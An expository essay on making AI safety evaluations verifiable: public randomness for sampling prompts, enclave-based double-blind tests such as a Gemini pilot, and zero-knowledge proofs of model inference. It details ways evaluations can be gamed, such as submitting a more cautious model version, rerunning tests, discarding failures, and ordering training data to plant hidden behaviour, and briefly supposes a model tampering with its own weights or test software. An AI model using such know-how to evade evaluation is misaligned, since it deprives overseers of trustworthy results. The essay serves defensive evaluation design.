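The bias can also enter when the owner first builds the suite. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues (2025) give the example of two models that each solve half of all possible tasks. If the suite contains only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A will look far better, even on a random sample of the suite. They argue that Humanity's Last Exam, a suite of very difficult questions, has a milder form of this problem. They say its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newer model.

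An auditor who reads a sample may notice that the prompts are oddly narrow, but can't see what the owner left out. Financial auditors and election officials have the same problem, so they separately check that the records are complete. For a safety suite, a public description of how the owner collected the prompts, dated before the model's release, would partly serve the same purpose.

### Lotteries, ballots and beacons

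People were drawing public samples this way long before AI benchmarks needed them. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) sets out a method for the IETF, which develops internet standards. Each year the IETF randomly chooses ten people from about 100 volunteers to sit on the committee that nominates its leaders. The official who runs the selection needs protection from accusations of favouritism.

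The official publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the exact selection procedure and the future random events that will decide the outcome. Government lotteries are good sources. Once the results are in, anyone can join them into a string, hash it with a counter and reproduce the selection. In Eastlake's worked example with 25 volunteers, dividing the first hash by 25 leaves a remainder of 16, which selects volunteer 17. The second hash is divided by 24 to select from those who are left. NoCherry's batch mode follows the same pattern but uses a beacon instead of a lottery.

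Eastlake's advice still applies. He warns against using stock prices, because trading suspensions and changes in rounding leave people arguing over which number counts. He also recommends that the source published last supply much of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with a little influence over that source could calculate the outcome of each option and pick the one they prefer.

His rule for errors in the list is especially useful for test suites. If a volunteer is found to be ineligible after the list is published, the official keeps the numbering, skips that person if selected and takes the next one drawn. Deleting the entry would shorten the list and could change every selection. An evaluator who finds a broken prompt could also leave it in the list and skip it if it is drawn. But whether a prompt is broken is a matter of opinion, while the IETF judges eligibility mainly by attendance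 records. An evaluator free to skip prompts after seeing the answers could again choose which results to count, so someone else should decide which prompts are broken, without knowing the model's answers.

Eastlake also calculates that a fair draw of ten people from 100 needs 44 random bits to give every possible committee a chance. By the same formula, drawing 100 prompts from 1,000 needs about 464 bits, but NoCherry's beacon values have only 256. Most possible samples can therefore never come up for a given commitment. This doesn't help a cheat, because nobody can tell before the draw which samples are excluded.

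The IETF draft *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (2023), intended to replace Eastlake's document, notes that others have used similar or identical techniques elsewhere.

Karamuk and colleagues point to another model, the risk-limiting audits used in elections. Officials fix a list of all the ballots, generate a seed in public, often by rolling dice, and check a random sample of paper ballots by hand. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest helped prompt the agency's beacon project by pointing out that public randomness could be valuable for auditing voting machines. The project aims to stop auditors from biasing a selection, or being accused of it, and to stop the people under audit from learning the selection in advance.

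Brandão (2021) stresses in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that a publicly auditable process needs a precise, deterministic specification of how to use the beacon value, as well as the value itself. An evaluator who announced only that a beacon value would determine which 100 prompts to use could still choose the selection formula afterwards. NIST published a draft technical standard for beacons in 2019, *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, by Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, and was still working on it in January 2025.

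*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) brought these ideas to government software that makes random choices, such as the lottery for US visas. A computer can rerun a lottery thousands of times in minutes, so an official could keep rerunning it until a favoured applicant wins. To prevent this, the paper proposes publishing a commitment to the program in advance and deriving all its random choices from one recorded seed that the official can't control.

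They also describe a subtler trick, in which an official who can calculate the coming random values could rearrange the applicants so that a favored applicant gets the winning one, even with a fixed seed. Signing an ordered list before the seed exists prevents this, and a NoCherry owner does so.

Kroll and colleagues were wary of relying on one source of randomness, so they recommended mixing values from several parties. Some people distrusted NIST's beacon because NIST had once standardised a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely hidden a back door. Physical draws can also go wrong, as in the 1969 US military draft lottery, which favoured some birth months over others. NoCherry's beacon splits the trust differently, by requiring many computers to produce each value together.

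### PeerBench

NoCherry grew out of a larger proposal by Cheng, Glinka, Wolff and colleagues to run AI benchmarks more like supervised exams. The group built a prototype called PeerBench.

In PeerBench, volunteers write private tests, each with a program that scores the answers. A volunteer first registers a commitment to the test and its scoring program. The test then goes to all the registered models, and the volunteer records their answers. A public source of randomness picks a small part of the test, which at least three reviewers see as images that are hard to copy. They check that this part matches the commitment, rerun the scoring and rate the quality of that part from −1 to 2. When a test is retired, PeerBench publishes all of it, so anyone can check the parts the reviewers didn't see.

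A model's overall score is a weighted average. If q is the average rating of a test, with more weight for reputable reviewers, and ρ_c is the contributor's reputation, the test's weight is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ_c / 100)).

For a contributor with a reputation of 100, a test that reviewers rate 2 has a weight of 1.7, and one they rate −1 has a weight of zero. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from bad tests, but the reviewers give their ratings after the models have answered, and they see at least some of the scores. Although the contributor can no longer choose which items count after seeing the results, a reviewer who wants a certain model to do well can still reduce the weight of the tests it failed by giving them low ratings.

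PeerBench assigns reviewers at random and lowers the reputation of those who disagree with the consensus. Contributors and reviewers also put down a deposit that they can lose for misconduct. These measures limit the damage one dishonest reviewer can do, but they also reward conformity, since reviewers can see each other's ratings and earn reputation by matching them. Asking reviewers to commit to their ratings before seeing the models' scores or one another's ratings would address both dishonesty and conformity.

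A central server schedules the tests, keeps the records and updates the reputations, so users have to trust whoever runs it. NoCherry removes the need for trust in one step, the choice of what to reveal. Cheng and colleagues also concede that the prototype falls short of their own standard for fairness. Ideally, contributors would write the tests before a model's release, and all models would take them at the same time. The prototype instead scores new models on request, which is more convenient but means a developer may have seen some of the tests when an earlier model took them.

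### Committing to a judge's score

Committing first and disclosing afterwards can also protect the grading. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) were concerned that an AI judge might favour answers from well-known models. In their protocol, the judge scores an answer without knowing which model wrote it, then publishes a hash of the score combined with a salt on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The protocol discloses the model's name only after the hash is published. The judge then reveals the score and the salt, and a program on the ledger checks them against the hash. The salt is essential because there are so few possible scores that anyone could otherwise hash each one and find the match.

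To test whether blind scoring matters, researchers had seven models score three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without naming the model that wrote each answer. Their evidence is weak. Of the 36 combinations of judge, answering model and broad question type they report, three showed a difference that reached the usual 0.05 threshold, and about two would be expected by chance. The largest effect they highlight, a rise of seven points, comes from a small group of political questions that they first analysed separately and later merged into a larger category. A preregistered plan would have shown which analysis they intended to rely on. They describe the study as a pilot and say the marginal results need larger-scale replication.

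Blind grading is good practice whether or not this study proves the need for it, but the ledger can't show that a judge was blind. It shows only that the score came before the model's name became public. An operator who runs both the judge and the tested model could privately tell the judge the name. A judge might also recognise a model by its writing style, as Pardasani and Singh note. The operator could also run the judge ten times and commit only to the score it likes. NoCherry's name rule could prevent that if it counted each combination of judge, question and answer as a name and allowed one committed score for each.

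## Testing a model when neither side sees the other's secrets

NoCherry can pick 1,000 prompts from a secret bank without anyone influencing the selection, but someone still has to give those prompts to the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt in plain text and could train on it. The evaluator could run the model on its own machines instead, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights (the numbers that training produces), which would give the evaluator a copy of the model.

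Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem, in which a model's owner and its evaluator each need some of what the other wants to keep private. In a safety test, the evaluator needs access to the model, and the owner needs the prompts to run them.

Their definition also covers assurances, such as which version of the model the evaluator is testing. A developer may prefer to keep that vague, because that would let it submit a cautious version for the test and sell a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that identifies it without describing it. An ID assigned by the developer proves little by itself, but a hash of the weights could serve the same purpose.

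Usually one side compromises. Evaluators often send their prompts through the developer's ordinary interface, under a contract that forbids logging. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue that such contracts may not prevent prompts from accidentally leaking into training data. They know of no case where an outside evaluator received an unprotected copy of a leading private model solely so that the evaluator could keep its prompts secret. Some test-suite owners hold back their best items instead. Bucknall and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a suite of puzzles, whose owners tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully secret one.

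### What an enclave can prove

An enclave is an isolated environment that a computer's owner can host but not look inside. Trask and colleagues explain how this works. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. Someone who inspects the memory from outside finds only encrypted data, and the temporary key disappears when the enclave stops.

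The signing key makes attestation possible. As the enclave loads its firmware, operating system and programs, each layer hashes the next before passing control to it. The chip signs the resulting hashes. Before sending any data, a participant checks that:

- the signature traces back to the manufacturer;
- the report contains a random value the participant has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report;
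- the hashes match the software the participant expects.

The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The participant uses this key to set up an encrypted channel, so the data goes to the enclave that produced the report and not to another machine.

A hash is useful here only if people know which software it belongs to. The usual solution is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the public source code and get an identical file with the same hash.

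Attestation doesn't show that the software is harmless. An enclave running a program that copied every prompt to the developer would still produce a valid report. The report also doesn't cover anything the enclave loads after the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this flaw in Meta's enclave system for WhatsApp, which loaded configuration files after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used those files to make the system run hostile code while the attestation still looked correct. The flaw was one of 28 issues the auditors found, eight of them high-severity.

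### The Gemini pilot step by step

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, low-cost model from 2025, inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the method double-blind because Google can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the weights.

In one run, AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety suite belonging to the industry group MLCommons. In the other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program that coordinated the work.

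Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in this order:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any code of its own.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together, they can exchange mock versions, such as a fake model that accepts prompts in the same format as the real one.
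5. Each party uploads its real code and data through an encrypted connection. The enclave decrypts them inside its protected memory.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever parties they agreed on. It then shuts down.

The sixth step is awkward when the code is secret, as a developer's often is. PySyft therefore lets each side black out parts of its code. A companion program, syft-restrict, checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The reviewer can then be fairly confident that the hidden code doesn't send the prompts anywhere.

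In the AILuminate run, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. The overview diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows the enclave releasing only aggregate scores, but here AVERI evidently received the answers themselves. The grading therefore seems to have happened outside the enclave, so attestation wouldn't cover it.

The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and a main processor that used Intel's enclave technology, TDX. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

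Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, the model's failure rate or any other score for either run. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to Trask and colleagues for "findings", but those findings concern the method, so neither account shows how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

Their overhead figure, less than 5% extra computing, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post about the H100, and they didn't report a measurement of their own. They consider the extra computing a minor problem now and say legal agreements and code review take up most of the effort, though they don't say how many hours these took.

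### Which choices the pilot left open

The attestation covers the software the enclave loaded. The prompts and weights arrived afterwards, and Trask and colleagues don't describe a hash of either in the signed report. They also don't mention a public log of runs, or say that AVERI published a commitment to the prompts before the run.

| Question | What the attestation can show | Whose word the rest depends on |
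|---|---|---|
| Did Google see the prompts? | Which software handled them | Google's, for code AVERI couldn't inspect |
| Who chose the prompts, and when? | Nothing | AVERI's |
| Did every answer count? | Nothing, since AVERI graded the answers after decrypting them | AVERI's |
| Was this the only run? | Nothing | AVERI's and Google's |
| Is the tested model the one on sale? | Nothing, without a hash of the weights | Google's |

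AVERI could have discarded some failures as unclear, and the attestation would still have been valid. Outsiders couldn't have noticed, because they don't know how many prompts went in or how many verdicts came out. The version of the suite is also unclear, because Trask and colleagues label the AILuminate material version 1.0 in one place and its hazards and grading criteria version 1.4 in another.

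The pilot did take some of these choices away from the developer. Google has the strongest interest in a good score, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either run. Google therefore couldn't have picked out the failures and argued that they were unfair. AVERI has no obvious reason to flatter Google's model, so its control over the count is less worrying than Google's would have been. But this argument rests on AVERI's motives, and it would be just as strong if AVERI had used an ordinary interface under a contract.

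Google could still choose which version of the model to put in the enclave. AVERI could have roughly checked that version by giving the same disposable prompts to it and to the public model. Similar answers would have made a crude swap less likely, but they wouldn't have ruled out a version that differed only on dangerous requests. Testing for that with realistic dangerous requests would have revealed those requests to Google.

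### Google as developer, cloud provider and verifier

An enclave's security normally depends on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer being separate. According to Trask and colleagues, the two would have to collude to break it, so a user who thinks that unlikely can trust the result. In the pilot, however, the cloud company was also the developer under test.

The method they describe has further safeguards against a dishonest cloud provider, but the pilot fell short of that method in three ways, all of which they acknowledge.

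First, they hadn't rewritten Gemini's code to use only open-source components, because they judged that too large an engineering task for the project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and syft-restrict couldn't check all of it against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The model server received prompts through a type of connection that works only between programs on the same machine. This is sensible but doesn't by itself prevent uninspected code from opening a different connection.

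Second, outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and compare hashes, because each build requires Google's private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party validates its build process.

Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. This departs considerably from the design, because Trask and colleagues say no participant should have to rely on a central verification service. It also weakens the argument about collusion. Google's service could approve an enclave running altered software without Intel's help, and AVERI might not find out.

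They reply that these are matters for future work, and concede that the third increases the trust placed in Google. They have a better answer about the chip manufacturer. Nobody outside Intel can rebuild the lowest layer of software on its chips, so users have to trust Intel for it. But that layer is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't prepare a special version for one victim. The chip's reports also include the security version it is running, so a participant can refuse an outdated one.

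That last protection matters because researchers have broken enclaves several times, for example by watching patterns in encrypted memory or by making two memory addresses point to the same place. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws, but some attacks require access to the machine itself, which a cloud provider has.

Still, Google is unlikely to have read the prompts. It would have had to subvert a security product that it sells to banks and hospitals, just to see some test questions for a small model, and AVERI would probably have let Google run the test under a contract anyway. A company would have a much greater incentive to read the prompts if the test decided whether it could release its most valuable model. In that case, the evaluator would do better to insist on a different company's cloud.

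*Double Blind Evals* was written by people from the five organisations that took part, and its lead author works for both Google and OpenMined. The paper is commendably candid about these gaps, but some of its claims would benefit from an assessment by security researchers with no stake in the project. For instance, it speculates that if an advanced model tampered with its own weights or test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. A report on what the enclave loaded at the start can't detect later changes, and the paper also warns that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the chip had signed the hash. Halting the enclave would need extra software that kept checking for changes.

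### The 2024 trial with public assets

OpenMined had tried a similar procedure two years earlier with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that put neither side's secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret tests.

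The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on the code and approving it. Running the model would take a larger share of the time in a real test, since a thousand prompts take longer to run than five, but approving the code wouldn't necessarily take longer.

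This trial was better arranged than the Gemini pilot in one respect. Microsoft hosted the enclave on its cloud, Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the services that verified the attestation, and AMD made the main processor. None of the three was the developer under test or the evaluator. Participants also received a shared log of everything that happened in the project. But the model's architecture was public and the evaluator could see all of it, so the trial didn't deal with secret code, which later caused the most trouble in the Gemini pilot.

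An evaluator could now look for a host that specialises in such tests. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, describes a "verifiable clean room" in which the auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and only the agreed results are released.

### TRUCE

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built *TRUCE*, an open-source platform with five ways to run a private test, depending on whom the participants trust. The suite owner can trust the developer and send it the prompts. If the model is open, the suite owner can run it and everyone else can trust the suite owner. The two sides can also trust a third party with everything, or use an enclave. The fifth option is secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides exchange scrambled data and compute the model's answers together without either seeing the other's secrets.

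They measured how much slower the last two options are than a trusted third party, using H100 processors. For Llama 2 7B, a small language model, each item took 0.0530 seconds with a trusted third party and 0.0535 seconds in an enclave, an increase of about 1%. Some smaller models had larger increases, up to about 18%, but these came to a fraction of a millisecond. These averages over ten short inputs on one processor support the claim that an enclave itself adds little delay, but they don't show what would happen with a very large model spread over many machines.

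Multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long as the trusted third party. It also required the two sides to exchange about 199 terabytes of data to process 5,153 items. At that rate, a suite of 1,000 prompts would need roughly 39 terabytes. That might be acceptable for a small, very important suite, and multi-party computation removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer.

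But the tested version assumes that both sides follow the protocol honestly. This is reasonable when the only concern is that each side might try to learn the other's secrets. It is much less useful against a developer that wants to cheat, because the developer could feed in the weights of a more cautious model without the evaluator knowing.

Rajore and colleagues also recognise that a private suite may be bad, and they want an auditor to be able to check its quality. If the auditor chooses which items to read, the owner can't steer the audit towards the good ones. The public then has to trust the auditor's choice, but wouldn't need to if a beacon chose the items.

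### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that addresses much more of what the Gemini pilot left open. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test data and the code that runs and scores the test. The developer then uploads its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and data.

The enclave runs the test and produces a single aggregate result. It signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. If someone dropped prompts, the data's hash would change, and the regulator would see that it no longer matched the agreed suite. The rules for exclusions, order and stopping are part of the code, so the code's hash fixes them too. An outsider who knows only the published hashes can check whether two models were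 given the same test, but can't judge whether the test is good.

The same design also links the test to the model that customers use. The developer runs that model in another enclave, which fetches the signed statement from the log and does not start if the model's hash doesn't match. Each customer can get a signed record connecting the model, its test result, the customer's prompt and the answer. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could take that record to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

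Rerunning the test until it gives a good score is harder to prevent. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three set-ups, and it gave toxic answers to 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of the prompts. They attribute the small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. If each run left an entry in the log, readers would see all three results. But their analysis excludes attacks that block network traffic, so a complete system would also need a way to stop an operator from suppressing an unwelcome entry.

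They built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 prompts from each of three public test suites. Amazon's enclaves couldn't use graphics processors, so the model ran on CPUs, which are very slow for this work.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
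| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. That ratio matches the price of four cores without an enclave ($2.61) compared with the graphics processor ($0.12). By their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

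Even so, the test would cost little. If the answers to the 1,000 prompts averaged 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), the enclave would take about 30 hours, which would be a nuisance, and cost $11.60. The graphics processor would take under 17 minutes and cost 24 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on graphics processors that support enclaves, but Rajore and colleagues' measurements on such processors suggest it could be far lower.

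Model size was the more serious limitation. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model, storing its weights less precisely, to fit it in the enclave's memory. An enclave can do the compression and sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A safety result for a compressed model is therefore only indirect evidence about the full one, which matters most when the result is close to the pass mark.

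As in the Gemini pilot, everyone has to trust a hardware company, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several companies' enclaves, so that readers can rely on whichever one they trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but puts the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the prompts or the weights.

### Adding a commitment to the Gemini procedure

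*Attestable Audits* assumes that a program can compute the score. AVERI used human graders, who can't work inside an enclave. AVERI could still make most of their work checkable by combining the pilot's procedure with the commitments described earlier.

Before the run, AVERI would salt and hash its prompts and publish the top value T of the resulting hash tree, the number of prompts, the pass mark and the grading rules, all with a trusted timestamp. The code that both sides approve would recompute T from the uploaded prompts and stop if the result didn't match. After the model answered, the enclave would salt and hash each answer in order. The signed report would include T, the hash of the weights and the list of hashed answers.

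AVERI would then decrypt the answers, grade them and publish a verdict beside each hash, so readers could spot any omissions. Hashing the weights might take about a minute, and the rest of the extra computing would take well under a second for 1,000 short prompts.

AVERI could still mark a bad answer as good. To guard against this, it could let a second organisation, bound to secrecy, regrade a random sample of answers, drawn with a beacon after AVERI had published its verdicts. Both sides would also need to register each run in a public log before it started, so that neither could quietly discard one.

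Google would have to do more to show that the tested model is the one its customers use. Customers could check the weights only if Google served the model from enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. It would be easier to let an auditor periodically compare the published hash with the weights on Google's production servers. Either way, even a small update would change the hash. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat the test each time, or agree with the evaluator beforehand on which updates are too small to require a new test.

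## Proving a score without showing the model

Anyone who relies on a test run in an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof removes that dependence because it shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true. A developer could use one to prove that its model earned a stated score on a fixed suite while keeping the weights secret. Anyone willing to trust the hardware can use an enclave instead, which takes much less computation.

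Suppose the suite owner has published T, the top value of the hash tree over the 1,000 salted prompts, and the developer has published h, a salted hash of its model's weights. The developer then proves that it knows weights W and a list of prompts such that:

- W, with its salt, hashes to h;
- the prompts, with their salts, hash to T;
- a model with weights W fails exactly 50 of the 1,000 prompts under the published scoring rule.

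The public sees h, T, the scoring rule and the number 50. The proof hides the weights and can also hide the prompts and answers from the public. The developer still sees the prompts, because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. A suite owner who wants to keep the items from the developer therefore needs an enclave or multi-party computation.

### Turning a model's run into equations

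The developer first writes out every step of the model's computation as a huge grid of numbers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of rule that can be enforced on such a grid: two cells must be equal, a group of cells must appear in a fixed table, or the cells in a row must satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, a row holding three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ and their sum z must satisfy z − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ = 0. A table handles steps that are awkward to write as equations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

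The proof system then encodes the grid as polynomials, so that checking all the rules means checking whether two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so comparing them at one random point is enough. If the degree is a million and there are 2^250 possible points, a false claim passes with probability below 2^−230. The developer must commit to the polynomials before learning the point.

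Usually no checker is online to pick the point, so the developer's software gets it by hashing the commitments. A dishonest developer could change the commitments and hash again to get a new point, but at these odds no practical number of attempts would be enough.

### What South and colleagues built

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the two sides. The software converts a model into a set of rules and produces two keys, a large one for writing proofs and a small one for checking them. For each item, the developer runs the model and writes a proof that weights with the hash H(W) turn that input into that output.

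They offer three ways to combine the proofs into a score:

1. The developer publishes all the proofs in a bundle. Anyone can check them, compare the outputs with the correct answers and compute the score.
2. A further proof confirms that all the individual proofs are valid and gathers the outputs in one place. This costs more and still reveals every output.
3. A custom proof checks the individual proofs, computes the score and reveals only that. Someone has to audit the code that computes the score.

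The bundle takes the least computation and lets outsiders look for problems the developer didn't mention, such as a face recognition system that works much better on white men. In a safety test, however, using it would make the 50 harmful answers public. The custom proof avoids this, but it needs a scoring rule that a program can apply, which is simple for multiple-choice questions. A proof can't cover grading by humans, and if an AI model does the grading, the developer has to prove the grader's computation too.

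South and colleagues tested eight kinds of small model. Each proof took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 parameters. For their largest language model, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and the proving key filled 219 GB. Checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so proving 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take one machine more than 17 years. Many machines could share the work, but this model was far too small to hold a conversation.

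### An order taken from the data's own hash

ZKAudit, a protocol by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, goes further by letting a developer prove how it trained a model. The developer publishes a hash of each training example and proves every step of the training. This produces a commitment to the final weights that outsiders can link to the committed data. An auditor can then ask a question about the data or the model, and the developer answers with a proof. One audit, which compared each of 1,020 flower photographs with a copyright holder's work, cost $108. The models were image classifiers and a film recommender, not language models.

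The order of the training examples matters because a developer can use it to plant hidden behaviour, making the model respond differently to particular inputs. ZKAudit prevents this by taking the order from public random values. If none are available, it uses the data itself:

1. The developer hashes each example with a salt and sorts the hashes alphabetically, so nobody can choose the order in which they enter the tree.
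2. The developer builds a Merkle tree over the sorted hashes.
3. The top value of the tree serves as the random seed. Hashing it repeatedly gives as many random bits as the shuffle needs.

The same method would work for the 1,000 test prompts. Once the owner has fixed the prompts and salts, they determine a single top value, which determines a single order. An outsider who knows the published hashes can recompute that order, so the owner can't move the likely failures to the back without creating a mismatch.

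But the owner can still change the data, and, as in NoCherry, a single new salt is enough to produce another random order. Suppose only the first 100 prompts count, and the model passes in about 11% of random orders. An owner who already knows the model's answers would find an order that passes after about nine attempts. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against a developer who manipulates the data.

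An owner who wants a fairly good order needs nine attempts, so retrying is practical here even though it was hopeless against the proof itself. Getting all 50 failures at the very end would take about 10^85 attempts. Taking the seed from a beacon after the commitment stops the owner from trying orders privately, though the owner could still register repeated commitments unless something like NoCherry's name rule forbids it.

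### Language models proved in 2025 and 2026

Both of these systems date from 2024, and proofs have become much faster since.

| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, on a CPU |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
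| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |

*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented the 2025 system in the table. The times for zkGPT and zkLLM come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). Another 2025 preprint claimed proofs for a larger model, Llama-3 8B, at 150 seconds per token on one processor core, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the preprint describes no experimental set-up and was not peer-reviewed.

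FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is the largest advance. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, which keeps the work manageable. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 graphics processor proves about 110 tokens per second. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. The VerInf figure is also for Llama 4 Maverick and comes from Anthropic's report, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

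At that speed, proving 1,000 exchanges of 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The proofs would fill about 19 GB, and checking them all would take under five hours. Proving still takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time that ordinary software needs to process the same text, but a developer could easily afford it for a single release, so cost is no longer the main obstacle for a suite of short prompts.

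The length of the exchange is a much bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. A frontier model may write far more than that while reasoning about one question, and a test of whether it can carry out a cyberattack may run for hours. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, which takes 398 seconds. But the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the length, and at 16,384 tokens it already makes up about half the total.

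Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. He recommends Sable for open models, where this doesn't matter. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, which developers of closed models may also want to keep secret.

None of these large systems has proved a total score for a safety suite. FlashProve proves individual replies, and a checker needs to see the prompt and the reply, so someone still has to count the failures. It also comes with no promise that the paper, the machine-checked mathematics and the working program match exactly. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with a slower, verified one on every test proof.

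### Proving a slightly different model

AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds during calculation, so the result can depend on the order of additions or on how many requests the computer is handling at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

The two versions don't always pick the same token. In a standard text, the most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions. Solberg reports a lower rate for FlashProve, 6.8% or 9.4% depending on the text. But differences accumulate over a reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies written by ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token.

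A different token usually doesn't make the answer worse. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. He didn't test refusals. If a model fails 2% of prompts and the maximum allowed is 3%, a rise of 1.7 points would put it over the limit.

The simplest solution is for the developer to serve the whole-number version to customers as well. Solberg wrote software that does this. It was slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the same model for single requests, but generated text at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 requests at once.

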